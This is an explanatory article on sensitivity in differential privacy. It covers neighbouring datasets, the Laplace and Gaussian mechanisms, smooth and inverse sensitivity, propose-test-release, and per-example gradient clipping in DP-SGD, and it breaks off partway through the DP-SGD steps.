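# Sensitivity in differential privacy: the most one record can change a result, and how this varies across training batches and rounds

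## What does sensitivity measure, and how does it set the amount of noise?

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for publishing statistics about people, or models trained on their data, while limiting what anyone can learn about any one person. A curator who holds the records computes the answer to a question and adds random noise to it before releasing it. The amount of noise depends on the question's sensitivity, which is the most that one record can change the answer.

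Exact answers can expose someone even when they cover thousands of people. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, give the example of a Mr. X, who is known to be in a medical database. Someone asks how many people in the database have the sickle cell trait, and then how many people not named X have it. Subtracting one answer from the other gives Mr. X's status. Refusing to answer suspicious pairs of questions is a weak defence, since a refusal can itself reveal information, and spotting the pairs can be computationally infeasible. Adding noise works better, because if each count may be off by a few in either direction, the questioner learns very little from a difference of 0 or 1 between them.

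Differential privacy limits only the difference that one person's taking part makes, not what people can learn from a study about the population in general. If research shows that smoking causes cancer, an insurer may raise a smoker's premiums. Dwork and Roth do not count that as a leak, because the research would have led to the same conclusion without the smoker's record.

### Neighbouring datasets and the guarantee

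The formal definition compares neighbouring datasets, which differ in one record. Researchers define this difference in two ways. Under add-or-remove, one dataset is the other plus one record. Under replace, the datasets are the same size and differ only in the contents of one record.

Let M be a randomised algorithm, which the literature calls a mechanism. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

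Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The inequality means that changing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. The probabilities come only from the mechanism's random draws. The definition doesn't assume that the data follow any distribution, and the inequality must hold for every pair of neighbours, including very odd ones that would never occur in practice.

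With δ = 0, the guarantee is called "pure" ε-differential privacy. When ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65. An adversary who knows every record except Alice's, and starts with even odds that Alice is in the data, can then reach odds of at most 1.65 to 1 after seeing the output, or a probability of about 62%. When ε = 0.1, the maximum probability is 52.5%.

The allowance δ needs to be very small. A mechanism that publishes each person's full record with probability 1 in 1,000, and otherwise withholds it, satisfies the inequality with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001. Yet on a database of a million people, it exposes about a thousand of them. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2016), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, reject this sort of "lottery" and note that δ should be much smaller than one divided by the number of records.

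The same ε gives different guarantees under the two neighbour relations. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so a mechanism that is ε-private under add-or-remove is 2ε-private under replace, as Kulesza, Suresh and Wang (2023) point out in *Mean estimation in the add-remove model of differential privacy*. A guarantee under replace does not imply one under add-or-remove, because replace leaves the number of records unchanged. A curator could therefore publish that number exactly without increasing ε under replace, whereas add-or-remove protects it. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide to private machine learning, describes the replace guarantee as roughly twice as strong for equal ε and warns against comparing ε values across relations. Papers still differ in which relation they use by default. *Dithered Gaussian Mechanism for Randomness-Efficient Differential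 Privacy* (2026) treats add-or-remove as standard, while Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) use replace in *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning*.

### Global sensitivity

Write f for whatever the curator wants to release, perhaps a count, perhaps a long list of averages. Its global sensitivity is

Δ = max ‖f(D) − f(D′)‖, over all neighbouring datasets D and D′.

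The double bars stand for the distance between the two answers. For a single number, that is the absolute difference. For a list of numbers, the distance is usually measured with either the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes in all the entries, or the L2 norm, which is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If a record moves one entry by 3 and another by 4, the change is 7 in L1 and 5 in L2. The gap can be much larger on long lists. A record that moves each of 10,000 entries by 1 makes a change of 10,000 in L1 and only 100 in L2. Laplace noise is scaled to the L1 sensitivity and Gaussian noise to the L2 sensitivity, a pairing that *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) takes as the baseline for auditing privacy software.

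Δ is the maximum over every possible pair of neighbours. It therefore depends on the function and not on the actual dataset, so an analyst can work it out before seeing any data. (Holding D fixed at the actual dataset gives a different quantity, the local sensitivity, which is often much smaller.) For some functions, Δ is too large to be useful. University of Washington's *Basics of differential privacy* (2025), a set of lecture notes, mentions a function that takes a huge value on one particular dataset and is zero everywhere else; any private version has to distort it badly. For other functions, the exact maximum is hard to find. An upper bound works instead, as the textbook chapter *Algorithmic Tool* (2021) notes, but a loose bound adds extra noise.

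*Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, published by Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith in 2006, introduced both the method in its title and the definition of differential privacy, then called ε-indistinguishability. The journal version appeared in 2016. Earlier work had added noise to sums, in which the curator converts each row to a number between 0 and 1 and adds up the numbers. The 2006 paper extended this to any function that returns a number or a list of numbers.

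Calibrating noise to sensitivity also required less noise in several familiar cases. Suppose a curator publishes a histogram, which counts the people in each of d bins. The older framework added noise proportional to √d to every count. But changing one person's record affects at most two counts, however many bins there are, so neither the sensitivity nor the noise on each count grows with d.

### Why noise of that size hides a record

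The Laplace distribution has a sharp peak at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides. With scale b, its density at y is (1/2b)·exp(−|y|/b). The Laplace mechanism releases f(D) plus a draw from this distribution with

b = Δ/ε,

using a fresh draw for each entry if f returns a list.

When f returns a single number, the density of the noisy output at any value z is proportional to exp(−|z − f(D)|/b) if the data are D, and to exp(−|z − f(D′)|/b) if they are D′. The distances from z to f(D) and f(D′) differ by at most |f(D) − f(D′)|, which is at most Δ. The ratio of the densities is therefore at most exp(Δ/b), which equals e^ε because b = Δ/ε. Integrating over all the outputs in a set S gives the inequality in the definition, with δ = 0. The same argument works for lists, using L1 distance.

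Suppose a database contains 120 people with some trait if Alice is left out, and 121 if she is included. At ε = 0.5 the noise scale is 2. A published figure of 123 is e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely if Alice is in the data as if she is not. A figure of 118 is more likely by the same factor if she is not. For any published figure, the two likelihoods differ by at most this factor. The noise has to be large compared with the change Alice can make to the count, but it can be small compared with the count itself.

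Laplace noise adds an average absolute error equal to its scale, and the error exceeds three times the scale about 5% of the time. Here the scale is 2, so the error averages 2 and exceeds 6 in about one of every twenty releases.

Gaussian noise follows a bell curve, whose tails are so thin that, far enough out, the ratio between the output's densities under D and D′ exceeds any fixed factor. No ε is therefore enough by itself, and δ has to cover those rare outputs. The standard deviation of the noise is σΔ, where Δ is now the L2 sensitivity and σ is the noise multiplier. Because the noise scales with Δ, σ alone determines the privacy. Pillutla and colleagues explain that telling D from D′ by looking at the output is no easier than telling whether a number was drawn from a bell curve centred at 0 or one centred at 1/σ, both with standard deviation 1. If σ = 1, an observer who starts from even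 odds can pick the right dataset at most 69% of the time. If σ = 7, that falls to about 53%.

Converting σ to ε and δ takes a formula. The classical one, valid for ε below 1, is σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε, which gives 9.7 for ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, showed that it asks for too much noise when ε is small and cannot extend to large ε, where the multiplier must shrink no faster than 1/√ε. They derived an exact condition instead. With Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve, the mechanism is (ε, δ)-private if and only if

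Φ(1/(2σ) − εσ) − e^ε · Φ(−1/(2σ) − εσ) ≤ δ.

For the same ε and δ, the smallest multiplier that satisfies the condition is about 7.0, which removes nearly half of the noise variance. Their derivation also shows that, for a given pair of neighbours, the left-hand side of the condition grows with the distance between f(D) and f(D′). Checking the condition at the worst case, the largest possible distance Δ, is therefore enough for every pair.

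For a single count, Laplace noise is the better choice at these settings, with a standard deviation of 2.8 compared with 7 for Gaussian noise. For the list of 10,000 entries, Gaussian noise is much better. It would need a standard deviation of about 700 on each entry, while Laplace noise would need a scale of 20,000.

### A count, a sum and a mean

Take a dataset of 1,000 people, ε = 0.5, and Laplace noise throughout.

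A count of people with some trait has sensitivity 1, because one record changes the count by at most 1. With the privacy parameter ε set to 0.5, the Laplace noise scale is 1/0.5 = 2. The scale would still be 2 for a million people, so the relative error shrinks as the data grow.

Next, suppose each record holds a value between 0 and 100, and the curator wants the total. Adding a record moves the total by at most 100, so Δ = 100 and the noise scale is 200. If the values average 40, the total is 40,000 and the typical error is half a percent.

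For the mean, suppose first that the number of records is public and fixed at 1,000, as it is under the replace relation. Changing one value from 0 to 100 moves the mean by 100/1,000 = 0.1. The noise scale is 0.2, and the mean is 40.

The choice of neighbour relation leaves some of these sensitivities alone and changes others:

| Quantity | Add-or-remove | Replace |
|---|---|---|
| Number of records | 1 | 0 |
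| Number of records with a trait | 1 | 1 |
| Histogram with two or more bins (L1) | 1 | 2 |
| Sum of values in [0, 100] | 100 | 100 |
| Sum of values in [−100, 100] | 100 | 200 |
| Mean of exactly 1,000 values in [0, 100] | does not apply: size varies | 0.1 |

The histogram row explains why the two versions of the founding paper give different sensitivities. In 2006, Dwork and colleagues used the replace definition and gave a sensitivity of 2, since one bin loses a person and another gains one. The journal version uses the add-or-remove definition and gives 1.

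The mean is harder to handle under add-or-remove because the maximum runs over datasets of every size. In a dataset with a single record of value 0, adding a record of value 100 moves the mean from 0 to 50, and noise scaled to that change would swamp any real answer. Dwork and colleagues, in the journal version of their paper, instead release a noisy sum and a noisy count, then divide the sum by the count. Splitting ε evenly between them gives noise of scale 400 on the sum and 4 on the count. With a true mean of 40, the result has a standard error of about 0.6, compared with 0.28 when the dataset's size is public.

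Much of that penalty comes from the choice of totals to release. Kulesza and colleagues have the curator release two other totals, the sum of x/100 over all records and the sum of 1 − x/100. A record with value x adds x/100 to one and 1 − x/100 to the other, which always add up to 1, so the pair has L1 sensitivity 1. The rescaled sum and the count, released as a pair, have L1 sensitivity 2. The two new totals add up to the count, and the first divided by the count, times 100, is the mean. With this change, and a specially shaped noise distribution for larger ε, their method protects the size of the dataset with almost no extra error. Its worst-case error matches that of the best possible method under replace, apart from terms that vanish as the dataset grows.

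The calculation so far takes the limits 0 and 100 as given. If an analyst instead sets the upper limit to the largest value in the data, the size of the noise can reveal whether one person is included, even if the analyst never publishes the limit. Suppose the largest value among 1,000 people is 100 and their total is 40,000. If one person joins with a value of 10,000, the limit rises from 100 to 10,000 and the noise scale from 200 to 20,000. The published total then has a probability of about 4% of exceeding 100,000. Without that person, exceeding 100,000 would take noise of 300 times the scale, which has a probability of about e^−300. The guarantee allows these two probabilities to differ by a factor of at most 1.65.

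The limits therefore have to come from outside the data, or from a separate private estimate that uses up some of the ε. For example, ages fit between 0 and 120 whoever is in the dataset. Where no natural limit exists, the curator picks one and forces every value into it, which *A glossary of differential privacy terms* calls clamping or clipping. This guarantees that the sensitivity is correct, but it biases the result whenever real values lie outside the limits.

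### Processing an output, and releasing more than one

Differential privacy is preserved under post-processing, meaning that any computation on a private output keeps the same guarantee as long as it does not use the original data again. A curator can round a noisy count or change a negative one to zero, and people can query a privately trained model as often as they like. If g is the later computation, its result lies in a set S exactly when the original output lies in the set of values that g maps into S, and the privacy inequality already covers that set. Post-processing can also recover some accuracy. Balle and Wang use it to denoise Gaussian outputs, relying on the noise distribution being public.

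Each new release from the same data adds to the privacy loss. If one mechanism is ε₁-private and another, with independent noise, is ε₂-private, then publishing both is (ε₁ + ε₂)-private, because the probabilities of the two outputs multiply and so do the factors e^ε₁ and e^ε₂. This rule, called composition, holds even if the analyst chooses the second question after seeing the first answer, and the δs add up in the same way. Ten counts released at ε = 0.1 each have a total ε of 1. Privacy loss has to accumulate in some way, because someone who could ask for the same count 10,000 times, with new noise of scale 2 each time, could average the answers and estimate the true value to within a few hundredths. The total loss allowed is therefore called a privacy budget, and each release uses up part of it. Simple addition overstates the loss when there are many small releases. The University of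 Washington notes give a bound on the total ε that grows with the square root of the number of releases, if the curator accepts a slightly larger δ, and the programs that track privacy loss in practice also use tighter bounds than simple addition.

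## Why can the noise not simply follow the dataset in hand?

Global sensitivity covers pairs of datasets that look nothing like the data a curator holds. This adds no extra noise for a count, but for the median, the worst pair requires so much noise that the published figure is worthless, even when no single record could noticeably change the median of the real data.

Scaling the noise to how far one record could move the answer in the real dataset breaks the guarantee, just as taking a sum's upper limit from the data did. Safe methods can provide much of the same benefit, though each has a drawback. The examples below use the replace relation.

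### Local sensitivity

The local sensitivity of f at a dataset D is

LS(D) = max ‖f(D) − f(D′)‖, over all neighbours D′ of D.

Local sensitivity, LS(D), differs from global sensitivity, Δ, only in that the dataset D stays fixed. If D varies too, the maximum runs over all pairs of neighbours, so Δ is the largest value of LS(D) over all datasets. *Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis* (Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith, 2011), the full version of a 2007 conference paper, introduced local sensitivity to private data analysis.

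Suppose a curator holds n values between 0 and a limit Λ, with n odd, and wants to publish the median. The sorted values are x₁ ≤ … ≤ xₙ, and the median is xₘ, where m = (n + 1)/2. The worst case is a dataset with m zeros and m − 1 copies of Λ. Its median is 0, but replacing one zero with Λ raises the median to Λ. The global sensitivity is therefore Λ, the entire range.

In most datasets one record has far less power. Replacing a low value with a high one moves the median up by at most one place in the sorted list, and replacing a high value with a low one moves it down by at most one place. So

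LS(D) = max(xₘ − xₘ₋₁, xₘ₊₁ − xₘ),

the larger of the two gaps beside the middle value.

In a dataset of 10,001 values running from 0 to 100 in steps of 0.01, the median is 50, its global sensitivity is 100 and its local sensitivity is 0.01. At ε = 0.5, Laplace noise for the global sensitivity has scale 200, which is far too large for a number already known to lie between 0 and 100. Noise for the local sensitivity would have scale 0.02.

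Some functions have little or no gap between local and global sensitivity, so adapting the noise to the dataset helps much less with a sum than it can with a median. For a sum of values between 0 and 100, the local sensitivity under add-or-remove is 100 at every dataset, the same as the global sensitivity, because someone with the value 100 could always join. Under replace, the local sensitivity is never below 50, because any record can change to 0 or to 100, and one of those changes is at least 50. Brown and Cho (2026) point out in *Beating Global Sensitivity* that if the values are unbounded, the local sensitivity of the mean is infinite at every dataset.

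### How the noise gives the data away

Nissim and colleagues have a counterexample that works for any odd number of records above one. With seven records it looks like this:

- D has five zeros and two Λs. Its median is 0, and no single replacement can change that, so LS(D) = 0.
- D′ has four zeros and three Λs. Its median is also 0, but replacing one zero with Λ makes the median Λ, so LS(D′) = Λ.

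The two datasets are neighbours. Suppose the curator publishes the median plus Laplace noise of scale LS/ε. On D there is no noise, so the published figure is always exactly 0. On D′ the noise has scale Λ/ε, and because it is continuous, the figure is exactly 0 with probability 0. Anyone who sees the figure can therefore tell which dataset produced it. Let S be the set of all outputs other than 0. Its probability is 1 under D′ and 0 under D, so the privacy inequality becomes 1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ. This requires δ = 1 whatever ε is, which guarantees no privacy.

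Setting a minimum noise scale above zero does not restore the guarantee. Suppose Λ = 100, ε = 0.5 and the minimum scale is 2. The scale is then 2 on D and 200 on D′. The output lands more than 20 away from 0 with probability about 0.00005 on D and 0.90 on D′. These probabilities differ by a factor of about 20,000, but the guarantee allows a factor of at most 1.65.

An observer can infer something about the size of the noise from the published figure, so if that size depends on the data, it can leak information about the data. The noise can safely depend on the data only if its size barely changes when one record changes. Zhao (2021), in *Adaptive DP I*, cites an attack on Diffix, a commercial query system, in which Gadotti and colleagues used the noise to infer private information about individuals.

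### Smooth sensitivity

Nissim and colleagues replace the local sensitivity with an upper bound S that changes slowly. It has to satisfy two conditions, for some small β > 0:

- S(D) ≥ LS(D) for every dataset D;
- S(D) ≤ e^β · S(D′) for every pair of neighbours.

The constant Δ satisfies both, but wastefully. The smallest function that satisfies both is the smooth sensitivity,

S(D) = max LS(D′) · e^(−β·d(D, D′)), over all datasets D′,

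where d(D, D′) is the number of records in which D and D′ differ. Every dataset in existence contributes its local sensitivity to this maximum, discounted by a factor of e^(−β) for each record that separates it from D. A dangerous dataset next door counts almost in full, and one that is a thousand records away may hardly count.

The slow change follows from the triangle inequality. If D and E are neighbours, any third dataset is at most one record farther from E than from D, so each term in the maximum shrinks by at most a factor of e^β from D to E. No smaller function works, because a bound that is at least LS(D′) at D′ may fall by at most a factor of e^β with each record changed on the way to D.

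In the seven-record pair, D′ has smooth sensitivity Λ. D has local sensitivity 0 but differs from D′ by one record, so its smooth sensitivity is Λe^(−β). With β = 0.02, the two noise levels differ by about 2%, whereas noise scaled to local sensitivity was zero for D and very large for D′.

For a general median, the curator needs to know how bad the local sensitivity can get after k replacements. The worst an adversary can do is take k values from around the middle and push them out to 0 or Λ. That leaves an empty stretch, beside the new median, between two values that used to be k + 1 places apart. So

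S(D) = max over k of e^(−βk) · max over t from 0 to k + 1 of (xₘ₊ₜ − xₘ₊ₜ₋ₖ₋₁),

where positions before the start of the list count as 0 and positions past the end count as Λ. A curator can compute this in time proportional to n log n. For the evenly spread values the inner maximum is 0.01(k + 1), and the discounted value peaks when k + 1 is about 1/β. A small β therefore means a large S, because it brings in more distant datasets.

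What β has to be depends on the noise. Between neighbours the output distribution now changes in two ways: its centre slides, because the medians differ, and its width stretches or shrinks, because the smooth sensitivities differ. Nissim and colleagues call a noise distribution admissible if each change alone alters the probability of any set of outputs by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), plus δ/2. Half of ε pays for the slide and half for the stretch. They work out constants for two families when f returns a single number:

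- Laplace noise of scale 2S/ε, with β = ε/(2 ln(2/δ)), which gives an (ε, δ) guarantee;
- noise with density proportional to 1/(1 + |z|^γ), for any γ > 1, multiplied by 2(γ + 1)S/ε, with β = ε/(2(γ + 1)), which gives a pure ε guarantee.

Laplace noise gives a pure guarantee when its scale is fixed, but not when the scale depends on the dataset. Stretching a Laplace distribution even slightly multiplies its density by a factor that grows without limit far out in the tail, so δ must be positive to account for the tail. To keep δ at 0, the density must change by a bounded factor when z is multiplied by e^β, however large z is. This rules out exponential decay, so the density must fall like a power of z, as 1/|z|^γ does. With γ = 2 this is the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no finite variance.

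Later work has reduced the error that heavy tails cause. Bun and Steinke (2019) used a relaxed guarantee called concentrated differential privacy, under which somewhat lighter tails are safe. One of their distributions, which Wang describes in *Propose-Test-Release*, is sampled by multiplying a Laplace draw by e raised to a Gaussian draw. For the pure guarantee, Hladík and Tětek found a much better distribution in *Smooth Sensitivity Revisited*. They call it PolyPlace, and it decays roughly like a Laplace distribution near the centre and like a power farther out. It also avoids splitting ε in half, because a modest stretch adds nothing to the worst-case privacy loss and nearly all of ε can go towards hiding the slide. PolyPlace works for any β below ε, whereas the earlier distributions needed β below ε/2.

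The table applies these formulas to the 10,001 evenly spread values at ε = 0.5. For PolyPlace it uses β = 0.1.

| Noise added to the median | δ | β | Half of all errors exceed | 1 error in 100 exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, global sensitivity | 0 | none | 139 | 921 |
| Cauchy (γ = 2), smooth sensitivity | 0 | 0.083 | 0.58 | 37 |
| Power law with γ = 4, smooth sensitivity | 0 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 4.8 |
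| Laplace, smooth sensitivity | 0.00001 | 0.020 | 0.51 | 3.4 |
| PolyPlace, smooth sensitivity | 0 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.6 |

Even the Cauchy version usually makes a useless figure decent, but one release in a hundred is off by 37 or more on a scale of 100.

If the noise depends on the data, readers of a published figure need to know the noise level to judge its accuracy. Nissim and colleagues observe that the curator can publish this too, because ln S changes by at most β between neighbours. With β = 0.02, using an extra 0.1 of ε to publish it adds Laplace noise of scale 0.2 to ln S, which usually gives the noise level to within about 20%.

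Small datasets gain little from smooth sensitivity. Brown and Cho consider a dataset in which every record is 0, so the local sensitivity is also 0. With 101 records, an adversary needs 50 replacements to reach a dataset where one more would move the median all the way to Λ. With the table's β for Laplace noise, the smooth sensitivity is then 0.36Λ, compared with less than 0.00004Λ for 1,001 records. To benefit much from the method, a dataset must be stable under dozens or hundreds of changes, not just one.

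The discount also weakens when f returns a long list, such as a gradient in model training, which often has a million numbers or more. For Laplace or Gaussian noise on d numbers, Nissim and colleagues give β = ε/(4(d + ln(2/δ))). With a million numbers and ε = 0.5, β is about 0.000000125. A dataset that differs in a million records would still count at 88% of its local sensitivity, so the smooth sensitivity can be close to the global one unless the dataset is even larger.

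Using S also requires computing it. Nissim and colleagues give efficient algorithms for the median and minimum of a list, the number of triangles in a graph, and the smallest total edge weight that connects all of a graph's points. But they also construct a function whose local sensitivity is 1 if a certain logical formula has a solution and 0 if it has none, so computing the sensitivity means solving a hard search problem. Approximating S does not automatically avoid the difficulty, because a careless approximation can jump between neighbouring datasets and leak information just as local sensitivity does. Where no algorithm is available, they suggest running f on many small random samples of the data and privately combining the results, since any one person appears in few of the samples.

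### Propose-test-release

*Differential Privacy and Robust Statistics* (Dwork and Lei, 2009) takes a more direct approach. In its simplest form, the curator guesses that the sensitivity is low, checks the guess privately, and refuses to answer if the guess looks wrong.

1. Propose a bound B on the local sensitivity without looking at the data.
2. Find the smallest number of records that would have to change to reach a dataset with local sensitivity above B. Add Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to this number. If the result is below a threshold, publish a refusal and stop.
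3. Otherwise, release f(D) plus Laplace noise of scale B/ε.

Testing directly whether LS(D) ≤ B would leak information. On the seven-record pair, with any B below Λ, the curator would answer on D and refuse on D′, so the refusal alone would distinguish them. The number in step 2 is instead the distance from D to a fixed set of datasets. Changing one record changes this distance by at most 1, so it has global sensitivity 1 whatever f is, and ordinary Laplace noise hides it.

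If D has local sensitivity above B, its distance is 0, but an unlucky noise draw could still push the result over the threshold, and the curator would then release an answer with too little noise. A threshold of ln(1/(2δ))/ε limits the probability of such a draw to δ, and the whole procedure is then (2ε, δ)-private. Brown and Cho use a more cautious threshold, roughly twice as high.

For the evenly spread values, the threshold is about 43 when δ = 0.00001 and the total ε of 0.5 is split equally between the test and the release.

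- With B = 1, it takes 100 changed records to reach a dataset with local sensitivity above 1. The test practically always passes, and the median comes out with noise of scale 4.
- With B = 0.5, the distance is 50. The noise scale halves to 2, but the curator refuses about 9% of the time.
- With B = 0.2, the distance is 20. The noise scale would be 0.8, close to what Laplace noise with smooth sensitivity achieves at the same ε and δ, but the curator refuses more than 99.8% of the time.

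So the method does worse than smooth sensitivity on this dataset, and it also needs a minimum amount of data. Changing about half the records can always move a median, so with fewer than about 90 records the test would usually fail at these settings, even if everyone reported the same value. Hladík and Tětek note that the method generally needs on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε records and cannot give a pure guarantee.

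In return, the curator need not know Λ. Dwork and Lei object that smooth sensitivity handles outliers badly, because one value exponentially far from the rest can inflate the noise exponentially, even where the local sensitivity is 0. The discount eventually outweighs any fixed outlier if there are enough records, but a curator with no upper limit on the values cannot rely on this. Their own median algorithm works for values of any size. A longer draft, Dwork and Lei (2008), *Differential Privacy and Robust Statistics*, sets out the steps. The curator first makes a private estimate s of the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the data, using the same propose-and-test idea. The curator then divides the number line into bins of width h = s/n^(1/3) and counts how many records would have to change to move the median out of its bin. If at least two would, no neighbour's median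 is more than h away, and noise of scale h/ε is enough. The curator adds noise to this count too, and answers only if the result exceeds (ln n)² + 1. Since a median near the edge of a bin would fail this test needlessly, the curator then tries a second grid, shifted by half a bin.

Dwork and Lei prove that, for data drawn from a distribution with positive density at the median and the quartiles, the chance of a refusal vanishes and the answer converges to the true median as n grows. But n may have to be large. Their algorithm uses a total of 6ε, and its δ is of order n^(−ε ln n). For 10,001 values with an interquartile range of 50, h is about 2.3. Keeping the total ε to 0.5 then gives noise of scale 28 and a δ of nearly 0.001, which is too large for a dataset of that size. With a million values, the same formulas give noise of scale 6 and a δ of about 0.0000001.

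The choice of statistic matters more than any of these constants. Dwork and Lei start from robust statistics, which studies estimates that a few extreme values cannot change much, because such estimates have low local sensitivity on ordinary data. Even a refusal can be informative, because an estimate that one record could double is a poor summary of the data as a whole. Northeastern University's *From Robustness to Privacy and Back* describes a later general method that turns any robust algorithm into one with a pure guarantee, which has no allowance for failure.

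### Inverse sensitivity

The third method measures changes in the records instead of changes in the answer. For each possible answer t, the curator finds the fewest records that would have to change to make t the true answer. This number, len(D, t), is 0 for the true answer and grows as t moves away from it. Like the distance in propose-test-release, it changes by at most 1 when one record changes, however much f changes.

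The curator then picks an answer at random, with

Pr[output = t] proportional to e^(−ε · len(D, t)/2).

Changing one record alters each weight by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). Each probability is a weight divided by the sum of the weights, and that sum also changes by at most e^(ε/2), so no probability changes by more than a factor of e^ε. This proves pure ε-differential privacy, and the curator never computes a noise level that could leak information about the dataset.

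Asi and Duchi named the method and gave the first thorough analysis of it in *Near Instance-Optimality in Differential Privacy* (2020). However, they call the basic version folklore and report that McSherry and Talwar had considered it when they developed the exponential mechanism, the sampling technique it relies on.

For the evenly spread values, suppose the possible answers are the multiples of 0.01 from 0 to 100. Moving the median by j steps takes j replacements, so an answer's probability is multiplied by e^(−0.25) with each step away from 50. Half of all errors are 0.03 or less, and one in a hundred exceeds 0.18. The noise is smaller than in every row of the table, and only about twice that of the unsafe scheme that used local sensitivity directly.

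On the seven-record pair, let the possible answers be the whole numbers from 0 to 100. Making any answer other than 0 the median takes two replacements on D and one on D′. The probability of publishing 0 is then 1.6% on D and 1.3% on D′, which is well within the allowed factor but close to the 1% that a uniform guess would give. A curator cannot publish the median of seven people split between two extremes both privately and accurately.

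Asi and Duchi also show how close this comes to the best any method can do. If two datasets differ in k records, applying the guarantee k times shows that the output probabilities differ by a factor of at most e^(kε). For k = 1/ε, this factor is e, about 2.7. A private method therefore cannot reliably tell the two datasets apart, and if their true answers are far apart, it must often be wrong on at least one of them. The natural floor for the error at D is thus the distance f can move when about 1/ε records change, whereas local sensitivity considers a change to only one. A method can beat this floor at D, for example by publishing f(D) for every dataset, but it then does worse on some nearby dataset. At ε = 0.5, changing two of the evenly spread values can move f by 0.02, so typical errors of 0.03 leave little room for improvement.

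The general result is weaker than the example suggests. To match the floor for an arbitrary function, the mechanism may need an ε larger by a factor of order log n, which Asi and Duchi concede "may be unsatisfying". For better-behaved functions, including the median on typical data, they reduce the factor to a constant. They also prove that for a broad class of functions, including the mean and the median, the mechanism beats Laplace noise with smooth sensitivity on every dataset.

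That comparison predates PolyPlace, and Hladík and Tětek argue that smooth sensitivity is still useful. The sampling step can add twice as much noise as necessary. For a plain count, where local and global sensitivity are equal everywhere, it amounts to Laplace-like noise of scale 2/ε when 1/ε would be enough. A bigger obstacle is computation, because the curator has to know len(D, t) for every possible answer t. This is easy for a median but intractable for an arbitrary function. It can be hard even where smooth sensitivity is easy to compute, as with the number of triangles in a graph. Approximations exist, but they are less accurate.

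The method needs adjusting when answers are continuous. Suppose 1,001 records are all 0 and the answer may be any real number up to Λ. Every answer other than 0 takes 501 replacements, so all of them have the same tiny weight. But the true answer is a single point, which has probability zero under a continuous density. The curator would therefore publish a uniformly random number between 0 and Λ, even though changing the true answer takes 501 replacements. Asi and Duchi fix this by giving every answer within a small distance ρ of t a count no higher than t's, so that the true answer's weight covers an interval. They suggest a ρ much smaller than 1/√n.

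The error bound also depends on the number of possible answers. Steinke (2023), in *Beyond Global Sensitivity via Inverse Sensitivity*, proves that, with probability at least 1 − p, the error is no larger than the change that k records could make, where k is (2/ε) · ln(number of possible answers/p), rounded down. With 10,001 possible medians, ε = 0.5 and p = 0.05, k is 48, which guarantees an error of at most 0.48 with 95% probability. The error actually stays within about 0.12 with that probability, so the bound is loose but useful. It also allows a large Λ, since a range a thousand times wider adds only 28 to k. When the answer is a list, the number of possible answers multiplies with every entry. For a list of a million numbers with 10,001 possible values each, k is about 37 million records, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for any smaller dataset.

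## What is the sensitivity of one training step?

Smooth and inverse sensitivity help least when the output is a very long list of numbers, and training a model means computing such lists from the data. The standard private training method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), uses global sensitivity instead. It keeps that sensitivity small by limiting how much each record can contribute to a training step.

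### Gradients and training steps

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into a prediction through layers of multiplications and other simple operations. The numbers it multiplies by are its parameters, and a large network has billions of them. Training adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. A loss function gives the prediction for each record a score, called the loss, which is higher for worse predictions.

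A simple model has one parameter, w, and predicts w·x for an input x. Suppose a record has x = 2 and the correct answer is 10. With w = 3, the prediction is 6 and the loss, taken here as the squared error, is 16. The slope of the loss with respect to w is 2x(wx − 10) = −16, so raising w slightly lowers the loss. A training step multiplies the slope by a small number, called the learning rate, and subtracts the result from w. With a learning rate of 0.05, w rises to 3.8, the prediction rises to 7.6, and the loss falls to about 5.8.

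A model has one slope for each parameter, and the list of these slopes is the gradient. Like any list of numbers, it has an L2 length and a direction. Averaging the gradients of all the records would give the best direction for the whole dataset, but this is slow with millions of records. Stochastic gradient descent instead averages over a small random batch, updates the parameters, and draws another batch.

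### Why the raw gradient has no useful bound

In the one-parameter model, changing the correct answer from 10 to 10,000 changes the slope from −16 to about −40,000. Limiting the inputs and answers doesn't limit the slope, because it also depends on w, which can take any value. Extra layers make this worse, since the slope for an early parameter includes a factor from every later layer. If each of 20 later layers multiplies its input by 3, these factors multiply to about 3.5 billion. Adding noise in proportion to such a large slope would make training pointless.

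Some theoretical work assumes that gradients have a maximum length. Carnegie Mellon University's lecture slides *Differentially Private Machine Learning* present an early version of private training whose proof requires every gradient to be no longer than a known constant. Van Dijk and Nguyen (2023), in *Considerations on the Theory of Training Models with Differential Privacy*, point out that this conflicts with another common assumption, strong convexity. A strongly convex loss curves upwards at least as fast as some parabola, so its gradient grows without limit away from the minimum.

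In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) shorten any gradient that exceeds a chosen length and add noise during training, rather than only to the finished parameters. They argue that there is generally no useful, tight bound on how much the finished parameters depend on the data, and that adding enough noise for the worst case would ruin the model.

### DP-SGD line by line

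Recent descriptions, such as Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, still follow the 2016 algorithm closely. Before training, the curator chooses a clipping bound C, a noise multiplier σ, a sampling rate q, a learning rate η and the number of rounds. Each round then has seven steps:

1. Draw a batch B, including each of the N records independently with probability q.
2. For each record i in B, compute the gradient gᵢ of its loss at the current parameters θ.
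3. Clip each gradient: replace gᵢ with gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C).
4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every entry of the sum.
6. Divide by the expected batch size, qN.
7. Multiply the result by η and subtract it from θ.

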